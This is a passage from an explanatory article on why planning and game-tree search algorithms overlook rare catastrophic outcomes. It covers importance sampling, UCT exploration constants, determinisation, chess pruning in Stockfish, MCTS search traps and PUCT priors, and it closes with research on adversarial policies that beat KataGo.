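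Drawing new samples at every step therefore does not fully protect the vehicle. A planner that misses an event now may well sample it a third of a second later, but by then it may be too late to respond gently, or at all.

One staged scene is weak evidence of how often this happens, so Luo and colleagues ran 15,000 simulated trials with each planner. Importance sampling cut the collision rate by a factor of nearly four, while travel times and smoothness of driving stayed similar. The plotted rates are all below 1 in 1,000. If those are rates per trial, each planner had fewer than 15 collisions, so the factor of four is approximate.

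More tellingly, raising the penalty for a collision did little to reduce collisions. If the planner had sampled collisions and still chosen the risky action, a higher penalty should have led it to choose safer ones. But the penalty has no effect when no sampled scenario contains a collision. Anyone who finds that a large penalty barely changes a planner's behavior could check the samples before raising the penalty further.

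The hand-made fix depended on near-collisions that had already happened, so it gives no extra protection against a kind of event nobody has thought of.

POMCP and DESPOT are still standard baselines. *Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a new planner against versions of both, on tasks that include crossing a pedestrian's path. The new planner generates promising sequences of actions very quickly, which lets it look much further ahead, up to 3,000 steps. It reached the goal more often than the others in every task, but its method addresses how to choose actions, not how to sample rare events.

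The theory still depends on the size of the worst loss, too. Liang and colleagues' convergence proof follows an earlier analysis based on a theorem about sampled averages. When samples follow the natural probabilities, the theorem covers only errors above a threshold, which is the largest possible reward or loss divided by the square root of the number of samples. With a largest loss of 10,000 points and 500 samples, the threshold is about 447 points.

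### When one bad draw hides a good action

UCT has a further difficulty because it uses earlier results to choose what to sample next. Its bonus for little-visited moves contains a constant, *c*, which has to suit the range of possible rewards. *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) shows that a single very large loss makes this constant hard to choose.

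They began with a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The player usually loses about 30 points per play on the first and about 70 on the second. In the hard version, each machine also has a 10% chance of a 1,000-point loss, which is a high probability for a rare catastrophe. The average losses are then 127 and 163 points, so the first machine is still better. With *c* set to 50, the UCT rule chose it only about 60% of the time, not much better than chance.

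The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the better machine loses 1,000 points on its first play, while the other machine settles near its average of −163. The better machine then needs a bonus of about 840 points to get another play. After 10,000 plays, its bonus is only 50 × √(ln 10,000), or about 152. The rule would take more than 10^121 plays to try the machine again. With *c* set to 400 instead of 50, it would take about 170 plays.

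A large constant wastes plays when there is no possible disaster to find. If neither machine can produce a loss of 1,000, the formula gives the worse machine about 530 of the first 10,000 plays when *c* is 400, but only about 13 when *c* is 50. A search tree can contain some positions where disaster is possible and others where it isn't, and standard UCT uses the same constant for all of them.

In this example, the rare loss makes the search give up on a good action. UCT tends to correct the opposite mistake, which is overrating an action because its disaster has not yet come up. It simulates such an action more often, and every simulation is another chance to find the disaster. Correcting the mistake takes many more than 1/*p* visits, however, and positions deep in the tree may never get that many.

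Kim and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **Adaptive UCB** keeps two versions of the rule, one with a small constant and one with a large constant, and learns from the results which to use at each point in the tree.
- **Thompson sampling with a mixture model** estimates ordinary rewards and catastrophic losses separately. It then draws plausible values for each action from these estimates and picks the action with the best draw, so it needs no exploration constant.

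Across many versions of the slot-machine game, adaptive UCB beat both the standard rule and ordinary Thompson sampling in 73% of cases, and the mixture model beat both in 78%. The small constant often did slightly better when only one machine could produce the disaster.

MineField tests the same methods in a full tree search. A rover crosses a 7 × 5 grid in which about a tenth of the squares hold mines. When the rover enters a mined square, the mine explodes with a fixed probability of up to 10%. The penalty is about 10 to 110 points for an ordinary move and 10,000 for an explosion. UCT with a constant of 100 stayed far from the best possible score even with the largest number of simulations tested. The other methods ended about equally close to the best possible score, but the two new ones got there with fewer simulations.

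In the last experiment, one of five drones loses its GPS signal and must change its route without coming too close to the others. It earns 100 points for each waypoint it passes and loses 10,000 for a near-collision. Kim and colleagues report each method's score relative to the average of all six. UCT scored 72% below average with a constant of 100 and 17% above with a constant of 10,000. The best single constant they found scored 18% above average, adaptive UCB 24% and the mixture model 28%. These scores combine waypoints, time and near-collisions, so they do not show how many near-collisions each method prevented.

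Both remedies also require the designer to know roughly how bad the disaster is. The designer has to choose the large constant for adaptive UCB, and in the mixture model Kim and colleagues set the initial estimate for catastrophic losses at −10,000. Someone who can supply that number has already identified the danger, though not necessarily where it lies or how likely it is.

### Copying the runs that come close

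Kim and colleagues also added splitting, a technique from rare-event simulation. It copies runs that get close to a disaster, so that more of them reach it. In the drone task, whenever a simulated flight came within 500 feet of another drone, the planner continued it twice from that point with different random events. It did the same at 200 feet. It then averaged the results of the copies, so the extra runs did not make a collision look more likely than it was.

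Suppose that a tenth of flights come within 500 feet of another aircraft, a tenth of those come within 200 feet, and a tenth of those end in a near-collision. Plain simulation finds an average of one near-collision per 1,000 flights. If the simulator instead continues each flight as two copies when it reaches 500 feet, and does the same again at 200 feet, 1,000 flights produce an average of four near-collisions. Each is given a quarter of the weight, which keeps the estimated rate the same.

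Splitting improved the score of every method Kim and colleagues tested it with. The gain was about 7.5% for UCT with either constant, 16% for adaptive UCB, 12% for the mixture model and 2% for ordinary Thompson sampling. Computing time changed by less than 10%. The results depended heavily on the distances and the number of copies, which the researchers chose by trial and error.

The method also requires that scenarios approach the disaster gradually. Two drones, for example, must come within 500 feet of each other before they can come within 200. In the tiger game, the tiger's position is fixed from the start and no scenario gets gradually closer to the bad outcome, so there is no intermediate stage to split on.

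### Planning for only the likeliest outcome

Some planners leave out even more and keep only one outcome for each action, usually the most likely one. This is called determinisation, and it removes chance from the problem so that existing software can solve it very quickly.

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes the planner that made the approach popular. The planner plans as if the most likely result always happens, follows that plan until something else happens, then replans from there. This simple method won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, in 2004.

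FF-Replan did well where mistakes were easy to repair. Fourteen of the competition problems involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes, and it succeeded in all 30 attempts at 12 of them. If the robot dropped a block, it landed on the table and the planner started again from there. In a driving problem with two routes, only one of which had spare tyres, FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts, while the best competitor succeeded every time. Yoon and colleagues write that the planner is "completely unaware" of outcomes that leave it stuck, because determinisation has removed them.

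The rule also removes unlikely successes. In one travel problem, each try at a journey had a very small chance of completing it, and the right strategy was to keep trying. FF-Replan never reached the goal in 30 attempts at the problem, because no journey ever ended in its simplified version. Four other planners succeeded at least 27 times.

Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the method did so well partly because most of the competition problems didn't test the hard parts of planning under uncertainty. They suggest drawing several random futures, making a plan for each, and choosing the action that comes first in the most plans. This would let the planner consider rare outcomes, but counting plans ignores how bad those outcomes are. In AsymmetricTiger, about 99 futures in 100 would produce a plan that starts by opening the right door, and the future with the 10,000-point loss would count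 the same as any other.

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, examined which problems a planner of this kind can solve well and which require reasoning about chance in advance. In one of their test problems, a car crosses a triangular road network where only some places have spare tyres. Pineda and Zilberstein (2014), in *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models*, used this problem to compare two simplified versions of the world. A planner that assumed no flat tyres reached the goal in 60 of 100 attempts on the smallest map, then in 15, 4 and 2 on the next three, and never on the six largest. A planner that assumed a flat tyre after every move reached it in every attempt on all ten maps.

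The chance of a flat tyre in this problem is 40% per move, so ignoring it is a much cruder mistake than overlooking a 1-in-1,000 event. Assuming the worst isn't a general solution either. Pineda and Zilberstein report that it does poorly in a car-racing problem, where no single choice of outcomes worked well. The best choice they found still produced plans 14% to 29% worse than optimal, depending on the finish line. Keeping two outcomes per action reduced the gap to between 1% and 7%.

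They also propose planning for a limited number of exceptions. The planner counts how many unlikely outcomes have occurred along each possible future. It considers every outcome until the count reaches a limit, then assumes only the likely ones will happen. With a limit of one, the plan covers any single mishap at any moment, however improbable, as long as everything else goes normally.

This leaves out far less of the danger than a plain cut-off does. In the earlier example, ignoring a 1% chance of a mishap at each of 20 steps leaves out 18% of the total probability. A planner that allows for at most one mishap leaves out 1.7%. If each step has two possible outcomes, that planner has to consider 21 sequences instead of about a million.

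In the racing problem, planning for one exception took 19 to 106 milliseconds on average, while the same search on the full problem took 3.5 to 4.9 seconds. When Pineda and Zilberstein counted planning time as part of the cost, the total was within 4% of a theoretical minimum.

The method misses disasters that require two mishaps before the planner can replan. One of the gaps behind Scooter's near-collisions was of this kind, because the vehicle can usually cope with one failed attempt to slow down but not several in a row.

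## What have chess programs overlooked by not examining every reply?

Chess has no chance nodes, so a hidden disaster is usually a strong reply that the program pruned as weak or never reached. Chess is useful for studying these oversights because programmers have pruned its tree heavily for decades and can often expose a mistake by searching deeper.

The 2025 source code of Stockfish, an open-source program stronger than any human player, contains all the forward-pruning methods described below. Its developers keep adjusting the exact numbers these methods use. Chess programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one player.

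### Letting a player pass

Null-move pruning applies when the player to move seems to be doing so well that the opponent would have avoided the position. In alpha-beta terms, the value estimate is already at or above beta. To check this with little computation, the program lets the player pass, which the rules of chess forbid, and searches from the opponent's turn to a reduced depth. If the player's value is still at least beta, the program assumes that a real move would do at least as well as passing, and it skips all of the player's moves. With 15 plies left to search, Stockfish searches at most about 5 for this test.

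The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move worsens the player's position and the player would do better to pass. Suppose White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5. Each king guards its own pawn and attacks the other pawn. Whoever has to move must step away, which loses the pawn and then the game. If it is White's turn, White loses, but a null-move test lets White pass. Black then has to step away, so the program scores the position as a win for White.

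When a program leaves some of its own moves unexamined, its position normally looks worse or no different. Null-move pruning is an exception because it also adds a move, a pass, and in zugzwang passing is better than any legal move. A program heading for zugzwang will therefore overrate its position and may fail to avoid it.

The simplest safeguard is to skip the null-move test where zugzwang is most common. Stockfish never tries a null move for a player who has only a king and pawns, so it would search the position above normally.

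Zugzwang can also happen with more pieces on the board, and verification search is meant to catch those cases. In *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008) propose continuing with real moves at a reduced depth after a successful null-move test, instead of cutting the branch off. Similarly, when at least 16 plies remain, Stockfish repeats the shallow search with real moves, switches off null moves for most of that search, and prunes only if the result still holds.

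This guard seems to add little playing strength. A poster in the forum thread *What is verification search & what is it for ?* attributes this to the rarity of zugzwang. Stockfish's history also provides some evidence. A 2013 change, recorded in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20130409-2129*, raised the minimum depth for verification to 12 plies. According to the change note, raising it to 10 had seemed to gain 3.56 Elo points (the standard chess rating unit) over 16,000 fast games, which is about half a percentage point in the average score and close to the margin of error. Still, the developers chose to verify less often, and by 2025 the threshold was 16.

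### Searching unpromising moves less deeply

Chess programs sort the moves in each position and search the promising ones first. With late move reductions, they search the moves further down the list less deeply. If one of these scores higher than the best move so far, the program searches it again at full depth.

A reduced search can make a winning sacrifice look bad, in which case the program doesn't search it again at full depth. Suppose the sacrifice wins after 7 plies, the program has 8 plies left, and the reduction is 3. The reduced search covers 5 plies and finds only a lost piece. However, chess programs normally repeat the whole search at increasing depths until time runs out. If the reduction stays at 3, the program will find the win two rounds later, so it misses the sacrifice only if it has to move before then.

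Stockfish also drops some moves completely. With *d* plies left, it stops looking at quiet moves (roughly, those that capture nothing) once it reaches move number

(3 + *d*²) / 2

or about twice that number if the player's position has been improving. With 4 plies left, the limit is the ninth move, while a typical position has 30 or more. Other rules drop moves whose estimated gain is too small to matter, or which have rarely worked in similar positions.

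Stockfish doesn't apply these rules at the root, for a player who has only a king and pawns, or before it has found a move that avoids a forced loss. The last exception protects a player who has only one escape, because the program keeps looking until it finds that move. But it does much less to protect against a quiet winning reply by the opponent. The opponent usually has several other moves that don't lose, so the program can stop looking before it reaches the winning one.

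ProbCut, which Michael Buro introduced in 1995, uses a shallow search to predict the result of a deeper one. CHANCEPROBCUT, the chance-node method described earlier, grew out of ProbCut. Suppose the prediction errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 50 points. If the shallow result is 100 points above beta, the deep result has only a 2.3% chance of falling below beta, so the program prunes.

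Stockfish's version considers only captures and promotions to a queen. It tries the move, searches about 4 plies less deeply than usual, and prunes if the result beats beta by a fixed margin. A comment in the code says this prunes "(almost) safely". The exceptions include poisoned captures, where the opponent offers a piece as bait and punishes the capture only after the point where the shallow search stops. Such errors need not follow a normal distribution, so the 2.3% figure could be far too low in positions with these traps.

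### Pushing a loss out of sight

A program can also miss a loss without pruning any moves. In the 1970s Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and chess master, described what he called the horizon effect, in which a program delays an unavoidable loss until the loss falls just beyond the depth of the search.

Suppose a program plays Black, searches 4 plies and counts the material at the end. Black's knight has captured a rook on a1 and is stuck there, because White's king on c1 guards one exit and a pawn on a2 guards the other. White needs two moves to win the knight, moving the king to b2 and then capturing on a1. After an ordinary Black move, the search includes both king moves, and the program counts a loss of 3 pawns' worth of material.

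But Black can also push a pawn from e5 to e4, where it attacks a White knight. White's best reply is to take the pawn. Black then makes some other move, White's king goes to b2, and the search ends with Black's knight still on the board. The program counts a loss of 1 pawn instead of 3, so it gives the pawn away. On the next turn it may give away another. If it does, White still takes the knight afterwards, and Black has lost 5 pawns' worth of material instead of 3.

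Here the value estimate is wrong exactly where the loss lies, and the search chooses the line because of that error.

Quiescence search fixes a closely related fault. If the last ply is a queen taking a protected pawn, a program that stops there counts a gain of one pawn and misses the reply that captures its queen. Stockfish therefore continues past the normal depth with captures and a few other forcing moves until the position is quiet. This extra search wouldn't save the pawns in the example. Once White's king reaches b2, it is Black's turn, and Black can choose not to capture anything, so the search stops before White takes the knight.

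Extensions help more in that case. If a reduced search suggests that one move is clearly better than all the alternatives, Stockfish can search that move up to 3 plies deeper than usual. In the example, 2 extra plies after White takes the pawn would reach the capture of the knight. The search would then show that pushing the pawn loses 4 points in total, and the program would keep the pawn. Extensions take time away from other lines, so Stockfish stops adding them once a line is twice as long as the nominal depth of the search.

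### Mistakes about the opponent's moves are worse

In *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search*, Lim and Lee (2006) used a proof and simulations to study how often pruning mistakes change the move a program plays. They compared a program that prunes only its own moves with one that prunes only the opponent's.

A program that prunes only its own moves may underrate a position but never overrates one, so no worse move can overtake a correctly valued one. For example, if the best move is worth 5, the second-best 4 and the worst −300, a pruning mistake might lower the 5 to 1, and the program would play the move worth 4. If the program prunes only the opponent's moves, a mistake might raise the −300 to 9, and the program would play the worst move even though it had valued the other two correctly.

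Lim and Lee generated a million random trees for each setting, with five moves at every position. The program dropped three of the five moves at random, either at all of its own positions or at all of the opponent's. It almost never chose the fourth- or fifth-best move at the root when it dropped its own moves, but did so far more often when it dropped the opponent's.

The difference was slightly smaller in more realistic trees, where neighbouring positions had similar values. It persisted when the program pruned both sides but pruned one more heavily. Lim and Lee mention a small chess study that suggested the same thing, but they say it needs confirmation. Stockfish's 2025 code applies the same pruning rules to whichever side is to move, contrary to their advice.

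The second result concerns depth. A single mistake deep in the tree usually has no effect on the root's value, because one of the players has a better option elsewhere. With *b* moves per position, the chance that a change at a randomly chosen position affects the value two plies higher is at most 1/*b*. But searching two plies deeper multiplies the number of positions by *b*². If the rate of mistakes stays constant, the upper limit on the number that affect the root grows by a factor of *b* every two plies.

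With five moves per position and one mistake per 1,000 positions, a level 6 plies down has about 16 mistakes. Each has at most a 1 in 125 chance of reaching the root, so on average at most about 0.13 mistakes reach it. At 10 plies there are about 9,800 mistakes, each with at most a 1 in 3,125 chance, and the limit rises to about 3. In practice fewer get through, but the trend suggests that programs should prune less as they search deeper.

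Pruning at the root rather than at the last level added very little search depth in Lim and Lee's test. They gave several pruning schemes a budget of 1,000 positions and required each to return the correct value at least 75% of the time. The scheme that pruned only at the root reached an average depth of 5.76 plies, and the one that pruned only at the last level reached 5.67.

Stockfish does nearly the opposite. It never drops a move at the root, and it skips moves most aggressively near the end of the search. This may be reasonable, because the simulated programs pruned at random, while Stockfish uses estimates that are probably quite good at predicting the next few plies.

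### How often is there a trap on the board?

MCTS has more trouble than alpha-beta in games where a single move can lose at once. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) studied this in chess by looking for search traps.

They define a player as at risk if some available move would give the opponent a winning strategy, meaning a way to win however the player replies. If the win takes *k* plies, the position after the bad move is a level-*k* search trap. For example, in a level-3 trap, the opponent moves, the player replies, and the opponent wins. Minimax will always find such a trap if it searches *k* + 1 plies from the position before the bad move.

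Ramanujan and colleagues checked positions from 200 grandmaster games for traps after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies. After 47 plies, about 12% had at least one trap of level 5 or less. In 200 other games, where a third of the moves were random and a simple chess program chose the rest, the figure reached 15%.

Twelve per cent of 200 is only 24 positions, so the true rate in grandmaster games could plausibly be from 8% to 17%. The figure also includes blunders that no strong player would consider, such as allowing checkmate on the next move. It does show that such moves are available in ordinary games. Ramanujan and colleagues contrast this with Go, where one move is very unlikely to end a game abruptly.

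They then measured how UCT valued trap moves when it could examine as many positions as minimax needed to find the trap. Values range from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the correct value of every trap move is −1. Each row below shows one position.

| Trap | UCT's preferred move | Best move according to 7-ply minimax | Trap move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
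| Level 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

UCT rated the trap below its preferred move in all four positions, so it would have avoided these losses. But at level 5, its ratings of a reasonable move and a forced loss differed by only 0.010. Ramanujan and colleagues infer that UCT will also fail to detect less extreme mistakes and is likely to play one at some point in a full game.

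To test whether UCT had visited the trap too rarely, the researchers started the search from the trap position, so that every simulation passed through it, and let UCT examine up to ten times as many positions as minimax needed. The estimate for the level-3 trap quickly fell to −1. At levels 5 and 7 it generally stayed above −0.15, although in some runs UCT found the level-7 win after examining about five times as many positions as minimax.

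### Why UCT's averages stay high

More visits didn't solve the problem because UCT averages the results of all the opponent's replies. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies, and one wins immediately while the other 29 lead to even positions. After one visit to each, the average is −1/30, or about −0.03. Minimax would take the lowest value, −1. UCT's average reaches −0.5 only after half of all visits have gone to the winning reply.

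In a level-5 trap, the winning reply also looks ordinary at first. The opponent needs three correct moves in a row. If only one move in 30 is correct each time, a random playout will find all three about once in 27,000 attempts. The search has to find the last move first, then visit it often enough to change the average one level higher, and repeat this at each level up to the root.

Much of UCT's search goes deeper than it needs to. In the level-5 trap, nearly 70% of the search went deeper than the necessary 5 plies. In the level-7 trap, nearly 95% went deeper than 7 plies, and some lines reached 20.

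Averages are also slow to recover from a bad start. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, give a formula for this. If a position has an average value *v* after *n* visits and every later visit is a win, the number of further visits needed to raise the average to *t* is

*n* × (*t* − *v*) / (1 − *t*)

After 10,000 visits with an average of 0, it takes about 23,000 straight wins to raise the average to 0.7, or as many straight losses to lower a trap's average to −0.7.

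They also built artificial games in which one first move wins and the other loses by force, but the losing move leads to positions that are better on average. When both the win and the refutation of the losing move were shallow, UCT needed about 36 simulations to settle on the winning move if its first samples favoured that move, and 148 if they favoured the losing one. With a deep refutation, those numbers rose to 560 and 3,800.

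Ramanujan and colleagues gave UCT a better value estimate by replacing its random playouts with the evaluation function of GNU Chess, a free chess program. With 1,000 simulations, the new version scored 96.5% against ordinary UCT with 10,000. But even with 50,000 simulations, it was only about as strong as a 2-ply minimax search using the same evaluation function.

Sampling does have an advantage when there is no good estimate. Without any chess knowledge beyond the rules, UCT scored 74% against a 2-ply minimax search that valued positions by random playouts, and 96% against a 6-ply one.

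### Making a proven loss count

If averaging hides a forced loss, one solution is to record the loss separately once the search has proved it. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search Solver* (Winands, Björnsson and Saito, 2008) introduced MCTS-Solver, which marks positions as proven wins or losses and uses these marks instead of the averages. When a simulation reaches the end of the game inside the search tree, the program marks that position as a proven win or loss. A position is a proven win for the player to move if at least one move wins, and a proven loss only if every move loses.

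MCTS-Solver was tested on Lines of Action, a board game in which each player tries to connect all of their pieces and the game can end suddenly. After 5 seconds in one position, ordinary MCTS chose a capture that had won 67.2% of its simulations but was a forced loss in 8 plies. Another move, which had won only 48.2%, was a forced win in 7. Ordinary MCTS needed 60 seconds to switch to the winning move, while MCTS-Solver and alpha-beta each found it in less than a second.

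MCTS-Solver scored 65% against ordinary MCTS over 1,000 games. It also did better than ordinary MCTS against an alpha-beta program, but against the strongest version it scored only 115.5 points out of 1,000, compared with 69.5 for ordinary MCTS.

A solver can't prove anything until it happens to reach the end of the game. In *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids*, Baier and Winands try to speed this up by adding short minimax searches that check every reply. The program can run these searches during playouts, when it has visited a position a set number of times, or when it finds a losing move and must check whether the alternatives lose too. The searches are most useful in games with many shallow traps. Baier and Winands found the most shallow traps in Catch the Lion, a small relative of chess, while Othello had them only near the end. In the follow-up, *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations*, they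 name selective search and averaging as the reasons MCTS is prone to traps.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (Lanctot, Winands and colleagues, 2014) describes another approach. At each position, the program stores the usual average and a minimax value built from an evaluation function, then uses a weighted mix of the two to choose which move to explore next. In Breakthrough, a game about getting one piece across the board, a program using this method won 82.3% of games against the same program without it. In a strong Lines of Action program, the method won only 50.6%.

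They had hoped that the method would help with traps, but they couldn't construct a Breakthrough position in which it did. Their playouts already took any immediate win, blocked immediate losses and favoured capturing undefended pieces, and these simpler measures seemed to be enough. An efficient program with MCTS-Solver could deal with shallow traps even with random playouts.

The early chess results concern a basic version of MCTS with random playouts and no solver, so they don't show that every form of MCTS misses traps. Ramanujan and colleagues also found that better playouts can reveal hidden dangers in chess. In one position, a 2-ply search recommended a king move that allowed the opponent to trap a rook. A 9-ply search found the danger, but so did a playout between two 2-ply players. However, Breakthrough is simpler than chess, and none of this shows that good playouts can find a long,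 narrow winning line.

*Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) gives proofs a larger role by adding proof-number search, which directs effort to positions where a win or loss looks easiest to prove. The combined method beat basic UCT in all the games tested, winning up to 96.2% of games in Lines of Action. Some recent chess programs, such as Leela Chess Zero, replace playouts with a neural network.

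### When more search makes the choice worse

When a program misses something, letting it search longer can make its play worse, as Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) show in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. They built artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. When the player to move is winning, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, which they call the critical rate.

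At a critical rate of 1, every wrong move loses. At that rate, UCT made worse choices as it ran more simulations, for every exploration constant, number of moves per position and value estimate tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly in games with many moves per position and in searches that explored widely. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. Minimax also made worse choices as it searched deeper in these games, at critical rates of about 0.7 and above.

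The effect can occur even if every value estimate is perfect. In a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, 100% of positions immediately after the right first move are wins for the player, compared with 0% after the wrong one. Five plies later, the shares of wins are 69% and 66%. If UCT explores so widely that it visits all these positions about equally, its averages for the two first moves become almost the same, whereas a smaller search would have shown the difference more clearly.

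Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to estimate critical rates in large samples of chess positions. The rates were above 0.9 in about 40–50% of them. But they counted any change from a positive to a negative score as turning a win into a loss. In a nearly level position, a small inaccuracy can change the sign of the score, so the figure probably exaggerates how unforgiving chess is. They leave open whether real games show the same effect. Deeper search has generally made chess programs stronger, so the result is best treated as a reason to test whether more search helps in each new use.

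### Why the strongest programs still prune

A program that never pruned on a guess would overlook a lot too. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, can examine over 500 million positions per second. If it used only alpha-beta, with perfect move ordering and 35 moves per position, it would search about 14 plies deep in a minute and miss any loss beyond that depth. Stockfish's 2025 code includes a setting that takes effect only after a search with a nominal depth of 30 plies, though many lines in such a search are much shorter.

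Game results favour pruning. Stockfish 19, also from 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18, which corresponds to scoring about 56% against it. It also won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. These figures measure the whole program, not pruning alone, but they make it hard to argue that dropping branches on a guess is a mistake in chess.

Rare oversights also do unusually little harm in chess, because a missed reply can lose at most one game. If a new pruning rule loses 1 extra game in 1,000 through an oversight but wins 10 more by searching deeper, the developers should keep it. The same rule would pass a test based on game results even if that one loss were a disaster that outweighed all the other games combined, because the test counts every loss the same.

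## Why can a search guided by neural networks miss a losing reply?

Stockfish skips moves according to rules that programmers wrote and tuned. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and the programs modelled on it have no such rules. They use a neural network with a policy output, which gives each move a prior, and a value output, which estimates who will win. Their search is a form of MCTS without playouts. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program records the network's value estimate there and starts the next simulation from the root.

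The network learns from games that the program plays against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes this training for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The policy output learns to imitate the choices of KataGo's own search, and the value output learns to predict the winner. The search can therefore miss a reply that beats the program if the policy gives that reply such a low prior that the search hardly visits it, or if the value estimate is wrong when the search does visit it.

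### How long a low prior delays a visit

At each node, an AlphaZero-style search follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

This is the PUCT rule. *Q* is the move's average value so far for the player choosing it, *P* is its prior, *n* is its number of visits, *N* is the number of visits to the position before the move, and *c* is a constant.

Suppose values run from −1 to +1 and *c* is 1.5. The opponent has a reply that wins, but the search has never tried it, and its starting value is 0.1 below that of the best-looking reply. With *n* at zero, its bonus is 1.5 × *P* × √*N*. The bonus makes up the difference of 0.1 when

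*N* = (0.1 / (1.5 × *P*))²

That takes about 44 visits to the position if the prior is 1%, and about 444,000 if it is 0.01%. The number of visits is proportional to 1/*P*², so a prior 100 times smaller requires 10,000 times as many.

These visits are counted at the position where the opponent chooses a reply, not at the root. If a line gets a tenth of the visits at each step, a position four plies down gets only 1,000 visits from a search of 10 million. Replies there with priors below about 0.2% would still be unvisited.

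If the first visit to the reply gives a good result, the search soon returns to it. If the reply has a 1% prior and still looks 0.1 worse than the best one, the search visits it a second time at 178 visits to the position and a third time at 400. After 10,000 visits to the position, the search will have visited the reply about 15 times.

The example leaves out the favourite's bonus. If the favourite has a 90% prior and has received every visit so far, including its bonus raises the number of visits before the search first tries the 1% reply from 44 to about 180. For the 0.01% reply, the number rises from 444,000 to about 462,000.

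The estimate of 44 visits for the 1% reply also assumes a starting value for the untried reply, and programs set this value differently. KataGo takes the average value of the current position and subtracts a penalty that grows with the total prior of the moves already tried. The chess program Leela Chess Zero uses a similar reduction. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives its default constant as 0.33. A gap of 0.33 instead of 0.1 would raise the wait from 44 visits to 484.

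Other settings shorten the wait. Leela flattens the network's priors before using them, which can raise a prior of 0.01% to about 0.1%, and it increases *c* as visits accumulate. The figures of 44 and 444,000 illustrate how steeply the wait depends on the prior and are not forecasts for any particular program.

Training can make the neglect last, because the policy output learns to imitate the search's results, and a move that the search never tries adds nothing to those results. Leela's training procedure counters this at the root of the search tree by adding random noise to the priors and valuing untried moves as if they were sure to win, so that the search tries every move there at least once. This helps only in positions that the practice games reach.

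### Move 78

In March 2016 AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, played five games against Lee Sedol, a Go professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo won every game except the fourth, which it lost after Lee's surprising move 78.

According to DeepMind's account of the match, published by Google, that move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AlphaGo team, wrote in posts reported by NPR (2016) that the program made a mistake at move 79, when the output of its value network was about 70%, and that the output "dived on move 87".

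Neither DeepMind's account nor Hassabis's posts mention pruning, although a popular explanation among commentators is that AlphaGo had pruned Lee's move because it was so improbable. The 1 in 10,000 figure matches the smaller prior in the worked example, but DeepMind gave the same figure for move 37 of game 2, which AlphaGo itself played, and described it as the chance that a human would play the move. So AlphaGo's search could find and choose a move with that figure. It may still have neglected such a move deeper in the tree, where each position gets fewer visits.

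The timing is a bigger problem for the pruning explanation. By move 79, Lee had already played move 78, so AlphaGo was searching from the resulting position and the prior probability it had assigned to that move no longer mattered. Its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. Pruning might explain why AlphaGo allowed move 78, or why it overlooked Lee's follow-up moves, but the error DeepMind reported was in the value estimate.

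### A weak player that beats KataGo

To find repeatable weaknesses, which can't be identified from one lost game, Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves.

Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. They then trained a new adversary against this defended version, with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

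The new adversary exploits the way KataGo judges rings of stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large group that loops round and joins up with itself, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and these were its results:

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
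| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defended | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Undefended | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Undefended | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The attack's win rate against KataGo at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

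The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's method from its game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same researcher also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. He gave this estimate in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post about the attack. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. If rings arose only by chance, the flaw would hardly affect KataGo's results. But the adversary used it to beat KataGo in nearly every game. Using an adversary to find rare failures is also useful for testing.

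### Was it pruning or bad judgment?

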